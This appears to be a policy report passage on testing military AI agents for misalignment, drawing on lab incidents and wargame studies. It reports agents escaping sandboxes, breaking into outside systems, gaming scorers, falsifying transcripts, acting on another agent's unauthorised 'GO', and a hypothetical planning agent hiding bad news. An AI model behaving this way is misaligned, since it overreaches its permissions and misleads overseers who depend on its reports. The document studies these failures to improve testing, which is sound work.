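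The report about the ship got through because people trusted a fluent document, and the division's plan would get through for the same reason. Several checks would help in more than one of the three cases, whatever made the output wrong.

| Check | Chinese ship | Minab | Division's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person goes back to the original records | Compares the report with the manifest | Finds the 2019 note, if the databases are connected | Finds the engineers' warning |
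| Software blocks the use of old data | No help, as far as is known | Holds the target until someone verifies it | No help, because the report is current |
| Staff compare several answers from the same model | May expose a random misreading | Little help, because the data is wrong | Little help if every answer leaves out the bridge |
| Reviewers investigate afterward | Shows how the claim spread | Shows why nobody saw the note | Shows the omission, if they look past the bridge |

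The critics can reasonably conclude from the first row that a ministry that dealt properly with ordinary error would have little need to name misalignment as a risk. If its staff always checked the original records, they would find the bridge even without knowing why the agent had left it out.

This works as long as the checks continue. Suppose checking a plan takes an hour of staff time, and an ordinary error that gets through wastes 100 hours on average. Checking is worthwhile when more than 1 percent of plans contain an error. If a new model has an error rate of 0.2 percent, a check saves only 0.2 hours on average, and staff would reasonably stop checking. But suppose the model also has a disposition that distorts another 0.2 percent of plans, all in cases where bad news threatens a major operation, and each distortion wastes 5,000 hours. Checking would then save a further 10 hours per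 plan, so it would still be well worth the time.

The staff probably couldn't discover this from experience. In 300 plans there is about a 55 percent chance that none has the distortion, and the model's record would look excellent. A ministry that justifies its checks only by the rate of ordinary error will tend to drop them as models improve. It needs some other reason to keep checking the most important plans, and the possibility of misalignment is one. (A very high cost of failure is another, and a cautious commander might act on that alone.)

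Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "about whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". Lewis has found that civilian casualties often come from false assumptions nobody challenged, and thinks AI could speed up that kind of error. Checking afterwards would help the division too, since a review of why the ammunition was late could uncover the missing assessment. But a reviewer who doesn't know that a model can learn to leave out bad news might accept the bridge as the explanation and look no further.

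## Evidence that models act against their users' intentions

How suspicious that reviewer should be depends on whether current models act against their users' intentions, and they do, at least in tests. It is harder to say how often this would happen in a headquarters, because most of the evidence comes from AI companies' experiments and from a few of their tests that went badly wrong.

### Experiments and internal use

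The usual starting point is Anthropic's June 2025 study "Agentic Misalignment". Anthropic had already reported that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a supervisor in a simulation to avoid being shut down. Its researchers then put 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers into simulated scenarios, giving each a goal, a good deal of autonomy and an obstacle. Models that would normally refuse harmful requests sometimes resorted to blackmail or corporate espionage when the goal required it, and in extreme scenarios sometimes took actions that could have killed someone. Models from every major developer in the study did at least some of this, according to Anthropic's summary, which *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints.

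The researchers built these scenarios so that a model had to cause harm to reach its goal. The results show that ordinary safety training had not ruled out such behavior in any major developer's models, but they don't show how often it would occur in ordinary office work. Anthropic compares the models to an insider threat, meaning a trusted employee who starts working against the organization.

Evidence also comes from real work. In May 2026, METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, published a report on agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to The Decoder, the report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Agents escaped from test environments, gave themselves more access, fabricated results and tried to cover their tracks. The count is hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks the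 agents did, presumably a great many. The fabricated results are the most relevant to a military staff, because a planning agent mostly produces documents.

Anthropic has also described milder cases in its system cards, the reports it publishes about new models. Claude Fable 5 rationalized taking part in price-fixing during a business test, although it had earlier described the practice as unethical. Claude Mythos Preview searched for users' credentials. Anthropic mentioned both cases again in September 2026, when it had to explain a more serious one.

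### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could exploit flaws in software. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent had to attack a program and submit a hidden piece of text, the "flag", as proof of success. The agents ran in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) and should have had no access to the internet or to one another.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents used an internal software server as a message board, reached the internet through that server, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for ways to cheat on a test. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. An internal research model was responsible for most of this activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

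Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. OpenAI's security monitoring flagged unusual activity on July 19, and investigators connected it to the intrusion the next day. One OpenAI team had noticed an earlier warning sign in late May, an agent using a message board. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, but the staff on call decided that the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

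Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then spent six days at OpenAI. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they estimate that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The main motive was to learn how the automated scorer worked. Many agents already had the right flag, but they expected the scorer to check whether they had obtained it in the intended way. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so these agents could have stopped days earlier and passed.

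OpenAI found four patterns behind the behavior: cheating for reward, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorized communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. As evidence of the persistence, 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were ones OpenAI's models had never solved, though such tasks made up only 22 percent of the test (198 of 898). An agent planning for the division could face a similar situation if a commander demanded a timetable that the bridge made impossible.

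OpenAI also reviewed the training records and found that attempts to probe the test infrastructure became more common during one training run that contributed to the research model, and that training then reinforced them. OpenAI says only that this may have contributed to the later behavior. Still, it is a documented case of training rewarding a habit that nobody wanted, which is how the division's agent supposedly went wrong.

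Some agents also worked on hiding what they had done by researching ways to alter or delete their own records. METR found small falsified passages in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. This comes close to scheming, although the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, seemingly only to get a passing grade. The falsified passages would also have misled a person who read them.

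For an army, a smaller episode may be the most troubling. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because it recognized that nobody had authorized this. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the message as authorization and went ahead. Memorandum 11 asks for AI systems that respect the chain of command, and here an agent took an order from another agent that had no authority to give one. (Other agents refused to take part, and one described the attack as clearly unethical.)

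OpenAI strengthened its sandboxes after July, but in late September it paused training for a second time because agents had escaped again, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*.

### Four incidents at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet and found three incidents, in which Claude had entered the systems of three organizations. Anthropic managed to contact two of them, and neither had noticed the intrusion. It described the incidents on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the company disclosed a fourth incident in September. It dated from January, and Anthropic had missed it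 in its first search.

All four happened in tests that one outside partner had built. Claude received a fictional scenario and had to break into a target machine and find a flag. The prompt set no limits on where Claude could search. It also said that Claude had no internet access, but Claude did have access because of a misconfiguration.

| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
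|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, in four separate runs | Recognized that the company was real, assumed it was part of the exercise, and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed | Repeatedly concluded that it was in a simulation, and continued |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated organization's application | Concluded at first that it was on a copy of the internet, later realized the target was real, and stopped |
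| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic had made only a preliminary assessment |

In July, Anthropic judged the first three incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation, and it wrote in its reasoning that it believed this. In September the company withdrew that judgment, writing that it should not have made strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

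The assessment changed because of experiments. Investigators edited the evidence at a chosen point in a transcript and reran Mythos 5 from there. With clearer evidence that its environment was real, the model was more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions hardly changed. It stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Investigators also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence, one piece at a time and without the history, and these copies were much more likely to recognize signs of a real system. Evidently, the model could interpret the evidence correctly but did so less reliably when a correct interpretation would have meant giving up the task.

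Anthropic calls this "biased reasoning" and uses "recklessness" for the willingness to risk harm to finish a task. The other two models behaved somewhat differently. Clues that the attack was unauthorized made Opus 4.7 much less likely to proceed. The internal research model had stopped by itself, which Anthropic welcomed in July, but it continued in most of the reruns, so its earlier restraint may have been luck.

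The company also found that the models never departed from the exercise they had been given, coordinated with other agents, or tried to hide what they did. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other incident as severe.

### Misalignment, bad instructions or poor isolation

Isolation failed at both companies, and no outsider would have been harmed if it had worked. That failure explains how the agents reached other people's networks, but not why so many of them continued after writing that they were out of bounds.

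Kok Tin Gan, who runs a cybersecurity firm, blames the way people assign the work. He told PBS that anyone who gives an AI a goal and lets it choose the method should expect actions that technically meet the objective but fall outside the intended scope. This explanation fits Opus 4.7 well, because the prompt set no boundaries and the model responded to hints about authorization. OpenAI's follow-up tests also give it some support, because the tested model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the commercial ChatGPT product.

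This explanation fits Mythos 5 poorly. Better information about its situation barely changed the model's behavior, as one would expect if the cause were a disposition. The OpenAI agents are an intermediate case. Their instructions were incomplete and many of their tasks were broken, but some agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside the intended scope, and then attacked it anyway. A hundredfold drop in misbehavior under better instructions also doesn't mean the disposition is gone, since the same model misbehaves again once someone removes those instructions.

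OpenAI's technical report describes the models' actions as unintended and as a byproduct of their attempts to solve the evaluations. That is compatible with misalignment, since OpenAI wanted to measure skill and the agents pursued a passing score. Misalignment doesn't require a machine to have a grand plan of its own, and neither company found one that did. The division's agent has no grand plan either, but it tends toward plans that win approval, much as these agents tended toward finishing the test.

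Most of these facts come from the companies, which have an interest in how the public sees the incidents. Anthropic's second account is more credible than its first because it reflects worse on the company. OpenAI gave METR free use of its models and no other compensation, but it chose the period the investigation covered and could redact non-public information. The investigators had so much to read that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. METR has since agreed to investigate the Anthropic incidents as well.

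In Anthropic's first search, six of 141,006 runs went wrong, or about one in 23,500. When Anthropic simulated the circumstances of the worst incident, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80 percent of the time. The first rate depends mostly on how often a test happened to offer a path to a real target, while the second depends on what the model does when such a path exists. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, behaved this way about 30 percent of the time in the simulation. That is a large improvement, but still a high rate for anything that an army might connect to its stock records.

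### When a model thinks it is in a test

A scheming model behaves well when it detects a test. The Anthropic incidents suggest the opposite problem, in which models act harmfully when they treat their environment as simulated. Mythos 5 attacked real systems while its output described them as simulated. In the simulated replication, the newer models took harmful actions only after their output correctly identified the environment as a simulation.

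This makes the 30 percent figure ambiguous. The newer models might have stopped on the real internet, in which case the test exaggerates the danger. Or they might tend to conclude that they are in a simulation whenever that lets them continue, as Mythos 5 did, and then the figure could be about right. Anthropic says it is cautious about how far the result applies to the real world.

Testers also cannot rely on a model's own account of what it did. Mythos 5 gave inconsistent answers to follow-up questions about its conduct, and it was more willing to admit possible harm when investigators told it that no outside observer would see the answer. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity and found weak evidence that some of its statements were more confident than its internal state or inconsistent with it.

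The company's pre-release checks had not warned of misalignment this severe. It had never run a cybersecurity exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the exercise's limits. Newer monitors that can block an action as it happens caught these behaviors reliably, but a monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterward would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. A staff officer who judges a plan by the agent's own summary could be misled in much the same way.

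Armed forces have a particular reason to care about this because they spend far more time in exercises than in combat. A planning agent will see many invented enemies and simulated convoys, often on the same software it would use in a war. An agent inclined to treat awkward evidence as part of an exercise would therefore have many reasons to do so. This is extrapolated from cybersecurity tests, not from a cited experiment with a planning agent, but a ministry could test it at fairly low cost.

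### Concern among the companies' staff

The incidents have also alarmed people who build the models. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there, agreed, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). According to Fortune (2026), another researcher, Marks, said that developers can't dependably align these systems and that existing techniques merely "nudge AIs towards better behavior".

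Two months later, Mills (2026) interviewed more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. The sources said many employees no longer believe that the strongest unreleased models can be released safely, because the models have been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees think the problem can be fixed, and others want the companies to stop training new models. OpenAI replied that it has adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back.

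The sources are anonymous, and a belief about future danger is weaker evidence than a transcript. They also make a more specific claim, that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning entirely or write a deceptive "cover story" for the people monitoring them. If this is true, it weakens a safeguard both companies rely on. OpenAI found that its reasoning monitors would have caught the early activity more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but those monitors work only while a model's written reasoning reflects what it is doing.

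None of this shows that the models now in military service behave the same way. Hegseth's 30-day deadline runs from a model's public release, so a model that a company holds back would not reach a headquarters under that rule. But companies do release models after finding problems. In August, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model after finding potentially critical cybersecurity risks. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that the model was also misaligned. OpenAI has since released Astra, and a ministry would want to know what the company changed before doing so.

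### Simulated crises

The experiments closest to military work are simulated crises in which language models play national leaders. Rivera and colleagues (2024) let models choose among actions ranging from trade agreements and messages to cyberattacks and nuclear strikes, while another model worked out the consequences. All the models they tested escalated at first. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* reports that violent and nuclear actions were rare but appeared with most of the models. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. They found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts and that changes in the scenario strongly affected the models' behavior.

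In a more recent and much more detailed study, *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

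In 95 percent of the games, at least one model used tactical nuclear weapons. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action that the simulation's random accidents escalated to all-out war. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing. GPT-5.2's behavior varied most with the circumstances. In games without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17 percent of the time and lost all four of its games against the other models. With a deadline, it used them every time and won six of eight games.

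These results are alarming, but a tendency to escalate is different from the pursuit of an unintended aim. Payne had the models play leaders in a dangerous contest. He made one leader risk-tolerant and unpredictable, and in some scenarios he told the model that its opportunity might not come again. A model that threatens nuclear war under those instructions may be playing its part, and so may a model that deceives, in most cases. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 percent of the time when the stakes were low, but usually went further when the stakes were higher. It was deceiving its opponent, which many commanders would want.

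GPT-5.2's restraint is the better candidate for misalignment in these games. Without a deadline, it put avoiding escalation ahead of winning, even when it had correctly recognized that its opponent was exploiting this. Payne suspects the cause is training on human ratings, which rewards cautious answers, though nobody outside OpenAI can confirm it. A general who wanted to hold the territory would call the model misaligned, but a foreign minister might welcome its restraint. Payne's instructions didn't specify what a leader should ultimately want, so we can't tell from the games which of them is right.

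To test for unintended aims, researchers have to give a model an order it could disobey. A 2025 experiment with 12 models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5, came closer to this. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* reports that the models engaged in deception and catastrophic behavior without instruction, and launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's commands. Better reasoning didn't reduce the risk. This is the most direct evidence of disobedience in a military setting, although it comes from a simulation and the models are now old.

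Newer work has begun to vary the test conditions. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike? Try Asking It in Japanese* (2026) points out that Payne ran every game in English, and asks whether the cultural associations of another language could make a model more restrained. If the language of a prompt can shift a model's advice on nuclear weapons, an allied headquarters that works in several languages could get different advice from the same model without anyone changing its settings. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends the testing from escalation to proliferation and arms control.

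### How far this carries over to a headquarters

Payne's scenarios involve fictional states and stylized rules, and Payne notes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. The samples are also small. GPT-5.2 played twelve games against other models, eight of them with a deadline, and all six of its wins came in those eight. If deadlines made no difference, all six wins would fall in the deadline games by chance about 3 percent of the time (28 of 924 possible arrangements). That is some evidence that deadlines matter, but Payne made dozens of comparisons, and the deadline games also used different scenarios. The results give commanders reason to think that time pressure might change a model's advice, but the percentages are too uncertain to rely on.

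The cybersecurity incidents have the opposite weakness. The agents damaged real systems, but testers had told them to attack something and had run them without the safeguards that customers get. Anthropic thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has asked for a cyberattack. That is more reassuring for a staff officer who drafts convoy schedules than for a military cyber unit, which might well ask for a model without those safeguards and then tell it to break into something, as the testers did.

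Behavior that is rare on any one task can also occur regularly across a large force. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent can complete one staff task in 10,000 only by doing something its users would forbid, and that it does so in 30 percent of those cases. A force that assigns a million tasks a month would have about 30 such cases a month, though most officers would never see one.

There seems to be no public case in which investigators traced a failure of a fielded military system to an aim the model had learned. The chatbot's false report about a Chinese ship looks more like ordinary error. The lack of known cases is less reassuring because nobody has looked for them. Neither Anthropic nor the organizations it could reach noticed its incidents for months. Anthropic searched its transcripts only after another company's disclosure, and the first search missed one incident. Anthropic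 could not run such a search on the Pentagon's own systems, so the Pentagon would have to keep the transcripts and search them itself.

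## What testing and red-teaming would have to change

Most of the Pentagon's red teams act as adversaries who try to fool a model, poison its data or persuade it to break its rules. This finds real faults, but a team that only attacks could easily miss unwanted behavior that a model learned in training, because that behavior can appear without an attacker. Testing for it requires different tasks and, when the behavior is rare, far more trials. No method can yet show conclusively whether a model that can recognize a test has learned such behavior.

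### What red teams look for now

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, runs a program called SABER that attacks AI systems under battlefield conditions. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) uses the National Institute of Standards and Technology's definition of a red team, a group that emulates a potential adversary's attacks. DARPA's *SABER* lists known attack methods, including poisoning training data, placing printed patches where a camera will misread them, and stealing the model.

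The program covers driverless ground vehicles and drones, but not language models. When a prospective bidder asked about them, the answer in DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) was "No. The focus is on discriminative AI", meaning models that classify or detect things. Nathaniel Bastian, who manages SABER, explained in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that industry was already red-teaming language models but neglecting older kinds of machine learning on the battlefield. This split is sensible, but it leaves red-teaming of the language model in the division's headquarters largely to the company that sells it.

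SABER is still under way. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports that BAE Systems won a $3.9 million contract in February, and Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May. DARPA doesn't seem to have published any results from the exercises. It may never publish many, since researchers in the program need its approval to publish.

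The Pentagon has red-teamed language models in a different program, the Crowdsourced AI Red-Teaming Assurance Program. In its last known pilot, more than 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts compared three models, according to Fox's *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets*. The models were candidates for summarizing clinical notes and running a medical advice chatbot. According to Defense One's *800-plus 'potential vulnerabilities and biases' may afflict AI-infused medical services* (2025), the testers found over 800 potential vulnerabilities and biases. The Pentagon announced this in January 2025.

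A model can give biased or false answers without any adversary, so this program came closer to testing for misalignment than SABER does. But a clinician can often spot a false answer by reading it, while a tendency to leave out bad news might show up only across hundreds of plans.

In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence invited bids for a common testing system called MYSTIC DEPOT. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing* (2026), the system should test any supplier's model in the same way, on classified and unclassified networks. It should also run automated red-teaming with "adversarial prompts and attack patterns". Peck (2026), in *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned*, adds that it should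 audit agents safely and measure whether people working with AI do better than people or AI alone.

MYSTIC DEPOT requires benchmarks to have "gaming resistance", which could help with misalignment. The term presumably refers to suppliers that tune a model to a known test, but a model that behaves differently under test creates much the same problem. Another requirement, that bidders break complex abilities into small, measurable tasks, could make misalignment harder to detect. Testing small tasks is a good way to find out what a model can do, but the division's agent would pass every one, because it can read an engineers' report, work out truck weights and write a clear plan. Its fault appears only when it does all three for a staff that would prefer not to hear about the bridge.

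Congress has also concentrated on attacks. Section 1512 of the 2026 defense act requires a policy on threats such as tampering, leaks, prompt injection (hidden instructions in the material a model reads) and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules), according to Apollo Research's *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025). Section 224 lets the Pentagon set up AI institutes with their own test beds. Apollo suggests that these institutes also study threats from misaligned behavior, but Congress has not instructed them to.

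### Tests for a habit

Pistillo and Stix say military testers should look for at least these eight behaviors: undermining oversight, copying out the model's own weights, underperforming on purpose, sabotage, secretly passing on information, gaming a measure of success, gaining access to restricted tools, and lying. A model could do any of these without an enemy's help. Browne and Bailey come even closer to the division's case when they write that an aligned intelligence tool should not consistently "skew or omit information" because of biases in its training data.

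To catch the agent leaving out the bridge, testers would need a task long enough for two goals to come into conflict. They could give it a complete planning exercise, with intelligence files, stock records and a commander who has said she wants to strike on the second day, which the engineers' report shows is impossible. A matched version would be identical except that the commander doesn't mind waiting.

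Suppose the agent leaves out the bridge in 4 of 200 runs with the patient commander and in 20 of 200 with the impatient one. If the commander's mood made no difference, a split this uneven would occur well under 1 percent of the time. Ordinary error could explain the 4 omissions, but not five times as many when bad news was unwelcome.

Testers can use the same design to check whether a model behaves differently when it appears to be under observation. They keep the task fixed and randomly vary how much the setting looks like an exercise. Becoming less candid as the setting looks more real is a warning sign of scheming, but a model that becomes more candid may just be careless in simulations, as some models were in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests.

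The random assignment matters because sorting finished runs by whether the model wrote that it was in a test, though easier, can mislead. An odd scenario might prompt both the remark and the bad behavior, and a model's account of its own situation isn't always reliable.

Testers could also study the model's internal workings. If the plan omits the weak bridge but the model's internal activity shows that it registered the bridge, the agent probably didn't just overlook the report. These methods are immature, and Anthropic got only weak evidence when it tried something similar after its own incidents. They also require full access to the model. SABER will give its attackers varying amounts of access, from "white-box" (everything) to "hidden-box", to learn how much each level helps. A team looking for a learned habit would want white-box access every time, and getting it depends on the supplier.

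Sahoo proposes testing how well agents understand orders. Officers write down a set of orders and what they mean by each one, and testers rate how far the agent's interpretation of each is from the intended meaning, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent's score is 1 minus the average distance. This average can hide serious misreadings. An agent that understands 98 of 100 orders perfectly and takes the other two to mean the opposite scores 0.98, even if one of the two was an order to hold fire. Testers would have to look at the worst misreadings as well as the score.

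This testing has to continue after a model enters service. Pistillo and Stix want testing under realistic conditions to begin with low-stakes work on unclassified information, such as document automation, and move gradually toward more sensitive jobs. Testers would send worrying behavior back to the laboratory, where they could rerun the same situation thousands of times to see what the model might have done next. Sahoo would also have commanders occasionally issue inconsequential corrections to check that an agent still responds to them. In the published description, MYSTIC DEPOT's "continuous monitoring" is narrower and mainly means evaluating new models automatically as they arrive.

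### How many trials are enough

Suppose a model fails on a fraction *p* of tasks and each trial is independent of the others. The chance that *n* trials all come out clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 95 percent confidence, testers can rule out any value of *p* that would make a clean run less than 5 percent likely. The borderline value satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

which for small *p* gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. After 300 clean trials, then, testers can exclude only failure rates above about 1 percent.

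Passing 300 trials is a weak guarantee for software with so many users. A fault that appears once in 10,000 tasks has about a 3 percent chance of showing up in 300 trials. Testers need about 30,000 trials for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. GenAI.mil has roughly 500,000 heavy users. If only one in five of them gives the model a task each day, that is 100,000 tasks, and the fault will appear about ten times daily.

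The trials also have to be independent. Suppose testers write ten scenarios and run each one 30 times. If the model always does the same thing in a given scenario, the 300 runs amount to ten observations, and seeing no failures rules out only failure rates above about 26 percent.

Testers can catch a rare failure with far fewer tests if they know what to look for. Suppose one task in 1,000 involves bad news that threatens a major operation, and the agent hides the news in 10 percent of those cases. Its overall failure rate is then one in 10,000. A random sample of 300 tasks probably won't include any with such news. If testers write only tasks of that kind, 30 of them give a 96 percent chance of catching the agent at least once, about the same chance as 30,000 random tasks.

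This is probably the best practical argument for naming misalignment in a test plan. A tester who thinks only of unreliability has no particular reason to write tasks where candor is unwelcome. But the advantage disappears if the agent's real habit is one nobody thought of, and then the team is back to the 30,000.

### When a model recognizes the test

All of these figures assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in service. Suppose instead that it recognizes a fraction *d* of the trials as tests and behaves perfectly in those, but fails at a rate *s* whenever it doesn't recognize a test. The failure rate that testers can observe is (1 − *d*)*s*. After *n* clean trials the upper bound on *s* is therefore about

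3 / (*n*(1 − *d*))

| Share of trials the model recognizes | Upper bound after 300 clean trials | Upper bound after 30,000 clean trials |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.01% |
| 90% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 99% | About 99%, which is useless | 1% |
| All | None | None |

More trials help only if the model fails to recognize some of them, but testers don't know *d*. They can get some idea of it from what a model writes while it works, though a model may recognize a test without mentioning it.

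Pistillo and Stix suggest giving models realistic opportunities to misbehave during operational testing. They concede that these are hard to build and need constant updating, because newer models are better at detecting when they are being evaluated. Militaries have an advantage because their staffs often rehearse on the software they use in wartime, so a planning agent may have fewer clues that it is being tested than a model answering questions in a laboratory. But the similarity between exercises and war could also lead the agent to treat a war as an exercise.

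### Failure limits in existing test plans

Pistillo and Stix propose adding scheming evaluations to the Test and Evaluation Master Plan, which Pentagon programs already use to set out what they will test and what results they need. Before testing, an agency would decide which behaviors to look for, how many tests to run, how much access testers need, and what failure rate it would accept. A model would go through developmental testing in controlled conditions, then operational testing in realistic ones. If it exceeded the accepted failure rate in developmental testing, the agency would have to consider whether to continue.

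The limit should be set in advance, because a program manager who has promised users a model by a certain date can nearly always find a reason why one bad result didn't count.

The acceptable failure rate would depend on the job and the circumstances of the failure. Pistillo and Stix would tolerate some failures from a model that testers had given a bad goal and strongly pushed to pursue it, but perhaps none from a model that developed a bad goal on its own. They think the acceptable rate for warfighting could be zero.

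No number of tests can show that a model's true failure rate is zero, although a limit of zero is easy to apply to a set of tests. Limits above zero also take more testing than they seem to. To support a limit of one failure in 1,000 tasks with 95 percent confidence, testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, they need about 4,700 trials in total, with no other failures.

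The main objection to this plan is that no validated test for misalignment exists. Pistillo and Stix accept most of this objection, because they think tests can only turn up warning signs and the science is not close to identifying a precise threshold for scheming. A supplier whose model failed could reasonably ask how an omission in an artificial exercise relates to harm in a real headquarters. A model that passed might be the bigger problem, because officers could take the result as proof that it is aligned.

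Pistillo and Stix reply that limits should identify clearly intolerable models, not act as a strict pass mark. This answers the supplier fairly well. If an agent hides the bridge in a third of realistic exercises, a commander doesn't need a mature science of evaluation to keep it away from her convoys. The reply does less to address the risk of a false certificate. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* shows why that risk is real. It proposes, among other measures, standard AI safety thresholds in the procurement cycle, and buyers tend to treat thresholds as pass or fail.

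A ministry could find out how good its tests are by planting faults. It would train some copies of a model to leave out bad news, mix them with ordinary copies, and ask testers who don't know which is which to find the altered ones. The Pentagon has some of the necessary skills, since its SABER program plans to test poisoned data pipelines. If testers found seven of ten altered copies, the ministry would have only a rough detection rate, because the true rate could be anywhere from about 35 to 93 percent. A deliberately planted habit may also be easier to find than one that grew out of ordinary training, so this would only partly validate the tests.

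### What a clean result is worth

With even a rough detection rate, officials could judge how much to trust a clean result. Suppose they think there is a 10 percent chance that a new model has a serious unintended aim, and that their tests never raise a false alarm. A clean result would lower that chance to about 1 percent if the tests find nine in ten such aims, to about 5 percent if they find half, and only to about 9 percent if they find one in ten.

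A good set of clean test results can show that a particular version of a model, with particular instructions and tools, doesn't often misbehave in the kinds of situations the testers tried. Such results would rule out an agent that regularly hides bad news from an impatient commander, and give officers a basis for trusting one model more than another.

Testing can't show that a model has no unintended aims, or that it would behave as well when the stakes were real and it could tell. The results also don't automatically carry over to the next version, or to the same version after someone connects it to ammunition stocks, so testers have to start again when the supplier sends a new model.

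A bad result is more informative than a clean one because it shows that the model can behave this way, but testers still have to work out why it did. An agent that left out the bridge because it thought the whole war was a game may need a different remedy from one that left it out because it wanted the plan approved.

### Thirty days and forty-five people

Hegseth's 30-day target for fielding new models leaves little time for such tests. Kane and Chaudhry argue that limiting evaluation to a month defeats the purpose of fielding models quickly, because operators come to distrust a model whose failures nobody has identified and avoid using it. They also say that Memorandum 11 sets a one-month deadline, but its public text contains no such deadline.

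They also complain that the memorandum doesn't name an office responsible for assurance or direct any money to it. This is mostly right, though the White House did assign one part of the work. The Defense Secretary, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, and the Director of National Intelligence are responsible for the standard test methods due on October 3. The methods are to be published only "where appropriate", so they may exist without the public having seen them. The National Security Agency specializes in code-breaking and information security, so the methods will probably concentrate on attacks. The memorandum's only reference to red-teaming also suggests this focus, since it appears in a clause about helping companies protect their technology.

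The memorandum also ordered a plan, due on September 3, that should include a test range for national security AI. The range would be the natural place to run long planning exercises with conflicting goals. But it depends on funding from Congress, and the memorandum doesn't specify what the range should test for. Nguyen and Horowitz welcome the decision to bring testing in-house but warn that "a standard is only as good as the means to verify it".

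Staffing may be the tightest constraint. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the Pentagon's operational testing office from 94 people to 45, according to a memo and a defense official quoted by DefenseScoop. He wrote that some of the office's functions were redundant and affected the Pentagon's ability to deploy the best systems rapidly, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). The cuts also stopped supporting work at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research center the Pentagon funds, according to CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank*. The office may have grown since. Its size is only a rough guide to how many people are available to test AI, because it is responsible for weapons testing in general and other parts of the Pentagon also test AI.

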